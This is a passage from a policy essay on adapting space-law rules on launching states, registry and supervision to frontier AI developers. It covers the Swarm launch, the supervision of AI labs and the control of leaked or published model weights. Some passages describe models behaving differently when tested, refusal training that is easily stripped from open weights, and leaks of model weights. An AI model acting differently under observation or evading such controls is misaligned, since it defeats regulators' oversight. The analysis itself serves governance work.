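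The launch test is also unclear. The definition of a launching state that Schrogl and Davies (2002) quote from the Liability and Registration Conventions includes a state that "procures" a launch, but the conventions do not define the word. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether a state does this when one of its private companies buys a place on a foreign rocket. A UN working group, with Schrogl as chairman and Davies as secretary, reviewed the concept of the launching state. Its work led to the UN General Assembly resolution *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2005), in which governments still worked around the definition nearly four decades after the treaty. The resolution recommends that states pass licensing laws, consider agreements on joint launches and voluntarily report how they handle sales of satellites in orbit. Its preamble states that nothing in it is an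 authoritative interpretation of the conventions.

### Swarm's unlicensed launch

In April 2017 Swarm Technologies, a start-up in Menlo Park, California, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to fly four satellites, each about the size of a pack of cards. The FCC licenses private American satellites because they use radio. It refused in December because it worried that such small objects would be hard to track, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019).

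A month later Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian government rocket from an island off the Indian coast, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018). The FCC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), records that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it.

India was a launching state on any reading, since the launch used its territory and its government's rocket. The United States was the operator's state, and also a launching state if a private purchase counts as procurement. Both governments therefore had reason to care about the flight, but the American refusal had no effect at an Indian launch site, and the flight went ahead. The FCC later advised launch companies to be ready to remove unauthorised satellites from their rockets, according to the news report *FCC Issues Warning in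 Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*.

The FCC had more success regulating the company than preventing the launch. In February 2018, unaware of the launch, it approved a different set of Swarm satellites. In March an FCC official suspended that approval so the agency could consider whether Swarm was still fit to hold a licence (Serafini, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, 2018). In August the FCC (2018) temporarily allowed Swarm to contact the four satellites from ground stations in Menlo Park and in Buford, Georgia, but only to collect orbital and tracking data. That December Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to a five-year compliance plan and paid $900,000.

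The FCC needed no help from India because Swarm's office and ground stations were in the United States. American law forbids anyone to operate a radio station without the agency's permission, as the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* explains, and a satellite that cannot exchange signals with the ground is of little use. Swarm also needed licences for all its future satellites, which probably mattered more than the fine. The *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* (2018) called the fine "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior", and O'Rielly expected the bad publicity to do more. In October 2019 the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) gave Swarm a licence, with conditions, for a constellation.

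The case would have been harder if Swarm had put its engineers and antennas abroad. A state may make laws for its nationals anywhere, but von der Dunk notes that acting against them on another state's territory may require something like extradition. Likewise, a home state can discipline an AI developer that defies it as long as the developer has staff or computers there or needs further permissions from that state. AI companies may be more likely than space companies to act before getting permission. Analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times contrasted the satellite business with the technology industry, where companies have sometimes launched services before asking.

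### Flags and filings of convenience

Some companies choose the state that answers for them instead of defying it. Shipping is the best-known example. An owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia and run it from Greece, and the ship then sails under the law of its flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state but lets each state set its own conditions for registration, and some states compete for the fees.

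In space, a government's most valuable asset to rent out has been its right to file claims with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU gave priority to whoever filed first, whether or not the filing state had a space industry. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of around 100,000 people with no satellites of its own, claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then carried much of the world's satellite traffic, objected that Tonga meant to rent them out. Tonga gave up most of the claims, kept about six, and leased positions to foreign operators through a Tongan company.

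Only states could issue AI licences too, so a small state could offer lenient ones to attract companies. It would see little risk in this if it doubted that anyone would ever make it pay for an accident. It would also face less resistance than Tonga did. Orbital positions and frequencies are scarce, so other states objected to protect their own plans, but a lenient AI licence takes nothing away from a rival company. An AI treaty would have to create the right to object. It could let any party challenge a licence on the ground that the company has no real operations in the issuing state, and it could suspend recognition of the licence until the dispute is settled.

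### One developer, four countries

Drafters could tie a developer to a state based on where it is incorporated, where its managers and researchers work, where it trains its models, where the servers that run them are located, or the nationality of its staff and owners. These criteria often lead to the same state, but for a fairly ordinary company they could lead to different ones.

Suppose a developer has its legal seat in Singapore, while its chief executive and most of its 500 employees work in Paris. It trained its latest model over three months in Norway, in a data centre that belongs to an American cloud company. Servers in Virginia run the model for customers worldwide, and an American fund owns 30 per cent of the shares.

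| Rule for choosing the state | State or states that answer | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Singapore has a file on the company but few people to question |
| Main operations | France | The treaty must define "main" |
| Training site | Norway | Norway loses its hold when the run ends and the weights leave |
| Server location | United States | The company can move the service to another country |
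| Nationality of the largest owner | United States | The fund lacks a majority and can sell its shares |
| Launching state, by analogy | Norway for its territory, France and Singapore for ordering the run, perhaps the United States for the facility | All four may have to pay, and none is in charge |
| State of registry, by analogy | Whichever of those states they agree on | They may fail to agree |

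The table leaves out staff nationality because it doesn't help identify which state should answer for the company. Research teams recruit from many countries, and an engineer's nationality has little to do with who can inspect their work.

Under the usual reading of "national activities", several of these states would be responsible at once, since both territory and company nationality count. That helps a victim, who can choose among governments, but it is worse for supervision. The company might need four licences with conflicting conditions, or might persuade each regulator that another had already checked the model.

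French officials would be in the best position to act. They could enter the Paris office, read the company's records and order its engineers to shut down the service in Virginia, much as a government controls a satellite through its operators on the ground. Norway could have refused to allow the training run but could do little once it had ended. American officials could switch off the servers in Virginia, but the company could then restart the model elsewhere from a copy of the weights.

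The National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) proposes a related rule for satellites, under which the regulator would come from the operator's "jurisdiction of incorporation and primary operations". That works when both are in one country. In this example they are split between Singapore and France, so a treaty has to rank the two. The article also says maritime law handles similar problems this way, but the law that governs a ship depends on its flag, and flags of convenience exist because owners can choose the flag of a country far from where they work.

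The better rule would therefore make the state of main operations responsible, defined as the country where most of the staff who develop and run the models work. If the staff were evenly divided, the states concerned could choose one of themselves, as launching states do for registration, within a fixed period. The state of incorporation would be responsible until they chose. The other states would keep their ordinary powers but have to help the responsible state, for example with access to a data centre. A British-style exemption could spare the company duplicate licences.

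The European Commission, not the French government, enforces the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so France would answer to other countries for a company that the Commission supervised. The third sentence of Article VI, under which an international organisation and its member states share responsibility, offers a pattern for this arrangement, though the EU would have to join the treaty and accept the resulting claims.

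### Whether two home states would be enough

One could object that this matters little at present, because most frontier development takes place in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, and China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have theirs. The three largest data centres in the Epoch AI ranking described above are all American. For most of these companies, incorporation, staff and training point to one country, so Washington and Beijing could divide the companies between them without a general rule.

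This is a strong argument for starting with the two countries, since it would bring in the developers most likely to reach a dangerous ability first. The Outer Space Treaty also began with two rivals that conducted nearly all spaceflight. But the companies are less national than their headquarters suggest. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, grew out of a London company and still has its head office there. A rule based on the whole corporate group would make the United States responsible, while British officials would have easier access to many of the researchers.

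Some developers are based in neither the United States nor China. Mistral, the best-known European developer, has its head office in Paris and publishes many of its models. It has a smaller budget than the American leaders, so whether leaving it out matters depends on how quickly others can reproduce the leaders' work. Ho's best guess is that in about two years, a hundredth of today's frontier compute will be enough to match today's best models, and many companies outside the two countries could afford that. An agreement between the two home states would then cover the first developer to reach an ability but miss some of those that reached it later. The delay might still be valuable if other governments used it to prepare.

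The same limit applies to open-weight models. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones, so China could answer for the decision to release them. But once a model is public, a company in Brazil or the Emirates can train it further and offer the result to customers. Neither China nor the United States has authority over that company. Its own government does, but it has made no commitments if only the United States and China have signed the agreement.

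A two-state agreement would also give companies a reason to leave, and some of their links to a country are much easier to move than others. Changing a legal seat mostly involves paperwork and tax, and a developer can copy its weights abroad in hours or days. Moving hundreds of researchers is slower, and some will refuse to go. Replacing a large data centre means building another, which takes most of two years, and filling it with advanced chips, for which the United States can refuse an export licence. Because a frontier developer could reincorporate abroad quickly but would find it hard to move its main operations, those operations are a better basis than incorporation for choosing the responsible state.

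Relocation can also leave the old state with some power. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year, China's commerce ministry still announced a review of the deal under its export control rules. A treaty could formalize this kind of power by borrowing from space law, under which a launching state keeps that status permanently. The country where a developer had its main operations when it trained a model would stay responsible for that model for some years after the company left, unless the new home state took over the duty by written agreement. That liability would give the old state good reason to ask questions before it let the weights go. This would be hard on a government whose company had left without warning, so the duty should probably be limited to what that government could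 have prevented while the company was still there.

### Satellites that run AI models

Both bodies of law could soon apply to the same machine. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. They would pass data by laser to each other and to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground, according to the FCC's public notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). CIO Africa's *Elon Musk Lays Groundwork For Space-Based AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that SpaceX had just bought xAI, the frontier AI developer that makes the Grok models.

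The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked it to refuse, and the concerns in the FCC's filing included collisions, failed disposal and casualties (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines. But the licence requires a first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the full constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX expects to start as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*).

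New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts the peak power of each satellite's solar array at up to 250 kilowatts. At that figure, about 4,100 satellites would match the 1,037 MW at the New Carlisle site, ignoring the power the satellites use to run themselves. A million would have about 240 times as much power as the site. These are SpaceX's plans, and it may launch far fewer.

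The state that answers for SpaceX's satellites is easy to identify. The company is American and launches from American territory, so the United States is the operator's state and a launching state, and would normally be the state of registry. Jurisdiction is more settled than the National Law Review article suggests. The article describes China and Russia asserting their laws whenever a satellite passes over them, but overflight gives them no such right, because no state has territory in orbit. It also attributes jurisdiction to the launch state, whereas Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives it to the state of registry. The article is right that European privacy law could also apply, since that law follows the people whose data a company processes.

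The American licence covers the satellite. The conditions New Atlas lists concern orbits, backup radio frequencies, debris and deadlines. None concerns which models the satellites may run or what those models may do, as one would expect from an agency whose authority comes from a radio statute. Whether the Article VI duty also covers the model depends on whether running it is itself an "activity in outer space".

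Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty clearly applies when the model flies the spacecraft, for example by deciding when to dodge another satellite. In *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Stefan-Michael Wedenig of McGill University argues that it also covers the people on Earth who write such software. He relies on a common view among space lawyers that an activity on the ground counts if people direct it primarily and intentionally at space. The developer's state would then have to authorise and supervise the work, since only that state has power over the developer. He notes in passing that a team spread over several countries could make several states responsible.

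Wedenig's argument does not cover the training of a general-purpose model that answers customers' questions, because its developer did not build it for space. But if the model runs in orbit, on a machine that a private company operates there, the computation is a space activity on a literal reading. The treaty also requires states to follow international law generally in their space activities. So if a company's model running in orbit broke into another government's computers, and the same act by a state would have been unlawful, the United States might be in breach under Cheng's reading of Article VI, even if it had been careful. If the model did the same thing from a data centre in Tennessee, the United States would owe only due diligence. Neither the victim nor the user could easily tell which machine had run the model, and the company could switch between them from one request to the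 next.

Satellite television gives some idea of how states would react. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted principles under which states should bear international responsibility for television that companies under their jurisdiction broadcast directly by satellite to other countries. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among those that voted against. They had accepted responsibility for satellites but did not want it extended to the programmes, and an American government would probably make the same distinction between a computing satellite and the AI model running on it.

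The line would matter more if the developer rented satellites. If the Paris developer in the earlier example ran its model on SpaceX's satellites, the United States would still have to supervise the spacecraft and could order SpaceX to cut the developer off. But the developer would have no staff in the United States for officials to question, and the satellites would not be on France's register. Under an AI treaty based on main operations, France would answer for the model wherever it ran, while the United States would answer for the satellites under the existing treaty. The AI treaty should make this division explicit, because otherwise France could argue that a model in orbit had become an American space activity.

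## Supervising the developer after the licence is granted

Once a treaty has settled which state is responsible for a developer, that state has to license the company and then supervise it. The Outer Space Treaty calls for "continuing supervision" but does not define how closely or how often a government must check. Space regulators have filled in the details over several decades, and their system works largely because they can check an operator's reports without the operator's help.

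### How regulators supervise satellites

A satellite licence carries conditions that last as long as the satellite. The FCC requires operators in low orbit to bring their satellites down within five years of the end of the mission, a limit it adopted in 2022 to replace a 25-year guideline. When it approved SpaceX's second generation of Starlink satellites that December, it required reports twice a year on failed satellites and on manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The FCC adds up the years that each failed satellite spends in orbit, and if the total passes 100, SpaceX has to stop deploying new ones until the agency has reviewed the cause. Conditions like these are fairly easy to enforce because they are numerical. In 2023 Dish Network paid a $150,000 penalty, the FCC's first over space debris, for retiring a television satellite about 120 km above its working orbit after promising 300 km.

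Outsiders can check such promises themselves. The US Space Force tracks tens of thousands of objects with radars and telescopes and publishes the orbits of most of them. Companies such as LeoLabs run their own radars, and amateur astronomers post the orbits of satellites that governments try to keep secret. A foreign government can therefore notice a missed disposal deadline about as soon as the licensing government does. The FCC refused to license Swarm's first satellites because it feared they were too small to track reliably. Radar reveals very little about what a satellite's computers are doing, but this has seldom mattered because the main dangers are collisions and radio interference, which outsiders can detect.

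American supervision still has a gap between launch and re-entry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio use, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. None of them has clear authority over a company that repairs other satellites, runs a private space station or mines an asteroid. A 2015 law lets American companies own what they extract from an asteroid if they respect the country's international obligations, but it gives no agency the job of checking that they do. When the start-up Moon Express asked in 2016 for permission to land on the Moon, officials had to improvise, using the FAA's review of launch payloads and assurances that the company volunteered.

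In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose, within 150 days, a process for authorising missions that existing rules do not clearly cover. Congress had by then debated competing bills for years without passing one, and an executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. Since 1967 the United States has had a duty to other countries to supervise such missions continuously, whether or not any of its agencies had the power to do so. An AI treaty could leave the same gap if governments ratified it before passing the laws their regulators would need.

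### What an AI supervisor would have to watch

A supervisor of a frontier AI developer would have to start with the models that only the company's staff use. Satellite pictures of a data centre cannot show these models, so the supervisor would need a list from the company, and an update whenever staff began using a new model.

Models also change after release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update the weights of their models almost every week. Some updates add advertised features, while others are closer to bug fixes. He expects the idea of a single, finished model to become even less useful if researchers find ways for models to keep learning as people use them. A regulator would therefore have to check whether its earlier test results still applied to the updated model.

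The supervisor would also need to check the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors for misuse by customers. A developer can relax a filter in an afternoon, perhaps because paying customers complain that it blocks harmless questions. An outsider can send the model test requests, but learns only how it responded to that account on that day.

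With AI agents, the supervisor has to know what they did as well as what they wrote. An agent may run thousands of commands on many machines. The logs of this activity are mostly the developer's own, and they are far too long for a few officials to read.

All of this consists of files and settings on private servers, so the supervisor has no equivalent of radar and can see only what the company shows it or the law forces the company to hand over. Even with full access, a supervisor could not rely on tests alone, because a model may behave differently in use. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a model will encounter, and customers will give it other tools, longer tasks and odder instructions. A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a satellite follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is tracking it. An AI supervisor therefore needs records of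 how the model behaves in use, for as long as the company uses it.

### The tools that exist

By December 2026 governments and companies had created several ways to look inside a developer, some of which had yet to start.

| Tool | Who inspects | What they may see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents on request, then the model itself, including its source code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
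| California's SB 53 | Nobody, though a state office receives reports | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new state office, which relies mainly on reports | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
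| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors, every year from 2028 | What the annual safety audit covers | No audit is due before 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists who work inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to show them | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Whether the company's controls work | No legal penalty |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself, either through the API that customers use or by examining the code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an inquiry by warning the Office about a model. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Office has little power over a model that a developer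 keeps for its own staff. The Office also has no staff stationed at the companies, so it has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for.

California's law covers some of what the European one misses. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers write all of these reports themselves, and no official has a right to enter their offices and check what they report. The law protects employees who disclose a danger, and they may be the state's only independent source of information.

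New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its new office is part of the department that already regulates banks and insurers. Illinois is the only state that requires safety audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. California followed in the autumn of 2026 with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which would help to settle who is qualified to carry out audits.

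Under a treaty, however, the United States, not California, would answer for its developers. The federal government could be responsible for a company that California officials knew more about than it did. It has no law comparable to California's, only an executive order from June 2026 under which agencies examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that developers are asked for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump had cancelled a ceremony to sign that draft because he feared the country would lose its lead over China because of it, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House presented the scheme as voluntary. The agencies' method for measuring models is classified, so another government could not tell how thorough the check had been. This pre-release examination resembles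 the FAA's payload review, and it ends when continuing supervision would have to begin.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team will make sure that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

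The accord's wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers models in training, so in principle the auditor's work extends to systems that the AI Office may never see. But the auditor reports to the company's board and is not obliged to tell the government what it finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves.

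They may struggle to do even that, since Crowell & Moring expects these meetings to raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Nautilus collected the criticisms that followed. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the companies could define safety on their own terms and would face no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Both objections are fair, though a company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an independent auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers.

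The administration has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, and that the White House said afterwards that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for adopting standards for the controls they will audit. Still, the dates make it easier to notice when a company has missed a commitment than it was with the original page.

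Embedded evaluators would go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a law requiring all American frontier developers to be transparent, undergo outside audits and host evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators. The closest precedent is probably in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each working plant. They see how staff behave day to day, which an annual audit cannot show. But these inspectors are public employees with legal powers, whereas an evaluator admitted by agreement sees only what the agreement allows, and the company can end that agreement.

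Congress could turn these promises into duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred American states from imposing new obligations on those subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive, but had not released the full text.

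Democrats won both chambers in November, and the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress unless the House and Senate pass it before January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objecting at a debate to blocking state laws for even three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." For other countries, the worst result would be a federal law that removed the states' rules and put little in their place, because the United States would then have even less supervision to show them.

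### Whether governments know enough

A regulator with every power in the table might still not know what to look for. *Silicon Sovereigns*, by the law professor Simon Chesterman (2025), offers an explanation, arguing that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. About 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI now join companies, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, roughly what Google spent on DeepMind alone. Chesterman also argues that the companies able to impose restraint have little interest in limits that would reduce their profits, and that users, who have an interest in safer AI, have almost no influence.

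Chesterman's later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), is more careful about what states have lost. He accepts that governments can still regulate markets, control chip exports and impose costs on companies. But a few firms decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. International agreements tend to avoid the problem. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to keep their laws on digital technology consistent with international law, including human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. An Article VI duty would close that particular gap.

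Chesterman is less convincing when he describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" in cases against technology companies. American judges found in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies, first in search and then in advertising technology. Private power has not prevented supervision in space either. Chesterman says Elon Musk dominates the American space programme, but SpaceX still needs the FCC's permission to put satellites into orbit.

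The FCC can supervise satellite operators without engineers as good as SpaceX's, since it only has to track how long dead satellites stay in orbit. An AI regulator would have to judge whether a safeguard works or a test gives meaningful results, so it would need staff skilled enough to work at the AI companies. Regulators without such staff tend to rely on the company's own employees. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

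There is some evidence that governments can acquire the skills. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, with an initial £100 million, and hired researchers from leading AI laboratories. It tests new models before their release with the developers' agreement, but cannot compel them. Ball argues that because only a few firms build frontier models, the government could oversee them without a huge increase in its own capacity. A hundred specialists would be far too few to supervise everyone who uses AI, but they could staff a team inside each of the leading American developers. I would not assume that every government could do the same.

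### Private inspectors under public authority

Ball would leave most of the inspecting to private organisations. The government would authorise several of them and oversee their work. Each would set standards, check that developers met them and certify those that did. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball prefers several certifiers to one regulator because they could try different methods and compete on cost and quality, and he thinks a central agency would adapt too slowly. A certifier could also pass safety information between rival developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

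The plan would need changes before a government could use it to meet an Article VI duty. Space companies cannot opt out of authorisation, so certification would have to be compulsory, at least for the largest developers. The protection from lawsuits would then be hard to justify, since Ball offers it as a reason to volunteer. The protection would also leave foreign victims of misuse with fewer ways to recover money from the company, which would give them more reason to turn to the company's government.

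The larger problem is that companies would choose, and presumably pay, their own inspectors. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a similar, long-standing arrangement in shipping has had mixed results. Flag states let private firms called classification societies inspect ships on their behalf, and the shipowners pay. An Italian society, RINA, had certified the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* before it broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted the French coast. French courts later convicted RINA and the oil company Total.

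Two changes would make private inspectors of AI developers more trustworthy. The regulator could assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from a levy on the industry, so that auditors would not lose clients for being strict. It could also inspect the auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

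The international rules on oil spills make the shipowner liable rather than the flag state, so a flag state loses little by tolerating a lax inspector. A government with an Article VI duty would have a much stronger reason to replace such an inspector. It would still need some specialists of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one. It would also need the power to see unreleased models and agents' logs, which a private auditor cannot grant itself.

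Governments can track another country's satellites with their own radars, but with AI they would depend on what the developer's home state chose to tell them. A treaty could require each state to share its auditors' main findings, or let foreign specialists join some inspections. Allies might accept that, but the United States and China probably would not accept it from each other, since an inspector who can read a developer's logs can also learn how its models work. They could more realistically start by exchanging the names of licensed companies, the standards that auditors apply and prompt reports of serious incidents.

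## Controlling copies of a model

The supervision described so far works only while a model stays on servers that its developer controls. Space regulators can assume that a satellite stays under its operator's control. A satellite licence covers one object in the orbit described in the application. One company sends the object commands, and the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over it under Article VIII wherever it flies. ITU rules require every satellite to carry equipment that stops its radio transmissions immediately on command from the ground, so the operator's government can have them stopped. Supervision ends when the satellite burns up in the atmosphere or the operator moves it to an unused orbit. SpaceX flies thousands of Starlink satellites, but it had to build and launch each one, and radar tracks them separately.

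None of this arrangement works once the weights leave the developer. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a state has no single object to register. The state could record a digital fingerprint of the file, but the fingerprint changes when anyone alters or compresses the weights. Each person with a copy becomes an operator, can train the model further, and is subject to the law of the place where they work. Nobody can switch the copies off remotely. Copies don't wear out, and a developer that asked everyone to delete them could never check that everyone had.

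### The size of a copy

In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), it has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in 14 minutes, and a fast home connection of 1 gigabit a second in 2 hours and 20 minutes. The file would also fit on a portable drive in a traveller's pocket.

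Anyone can shrink the model file by storing each number with fewer bits, though this loses some accuracy. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models, lists ten versions of different sizes. For most of them, it reports how often the compressed model and the original predict the same next token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

| Bits per number | File size | Time to send at 10 gigabits a second | Memory needed | Same next token as the original |
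|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 GB | 15 minutes | 1.2 TB | not given |
| 4 | 605 GB | 8 minutes | 630 GB | 97.8% |
| 2 | 378 GB | 5 minutes | about 390 GB | 95.6% |
| 1 | 233 GB | 3 minutes | about 256 GB | 90.6% |

The percentages come from the company that makes the files. A model that picks the same token nine times out of ten may complete far fewer than nine tasks out of ten, because small errors add up over a long task.

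The hardware needed to run the model is the remaining physical limit. The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters on any one piece of text, but it uses different ones for different text, so the computer has to hold all of them in memory. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips and that the official 4-bit version needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors to run. All the examples in the model's documentation use eight processors, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Staff at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, have confirmed that the model runs on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. Spider's Web reports that it produces about 15 tokens a second there, which is faster than most people read.

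Hardware therefore limits how much someone can do with a copy more than whether they can use one at all. One hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets a model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At 15 tokens a second that would take 77 days, though the actual time would be shorter because an agent mostly reads tokens, which is faster than writing them. A group running hundreds of attempts at once would have to own or rent a small data centre, which a government has a better chance of finding.

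### Weights that a developer publishes

Outsiders can gain a model's abilities when the developer publishes the weights, when someone steals them, or when a rival trains a new model on the original's answers. The regulator has a different person to license in each case.

Publication is the easiest to deal with, because the developer is known and acts openly. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and did so on 29 October. A regulator could have tested the model during those 23 days. But Mistral kept training it, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Tests of the preview would therefore have understated the abilities of the model people can now download. A licence for release should cover one exact version, and the developer should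 have to stop training it before the final tests.

The regulator should also assume that users will remove the safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4, as shipped, refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it has measured among open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that anyone with the weights can often reverse such refusal training easily, and that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access. Refusals barely hindered AISI's testers when they examined other recent open-weight models. According to News.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier.

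A regulator cannot license everyone who downloads a model, but it could license the companies that serve it to others. Mistral's terms make a similar distinction. Users may train the model further and put it in commercial products, but they need a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to it as a service. A company that hosts a published model for thousands of customers can be identified and fined, and the state where it operates could require it to monitor for misuse. Licensing these companies would not cover private users who run the model on a few processors of their own.

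Current rules treat the publication of model weights unevenly. The EU AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model above a compute threshold. News.at found nothing in Mistral's documents to show whether Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model. In the United States, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and apparently leave out open ones, so a developer could publish weights that no official had examined.

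### Weights that someone takes

Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider stole the weights of a leading closed model. The documented cases are leaks by people who had access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies were already circulating. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He mentioned that the copy carried a watermark, which can at least help a developer trace a leak to its source if each copy is marked differently.

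In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres, though not model weights.

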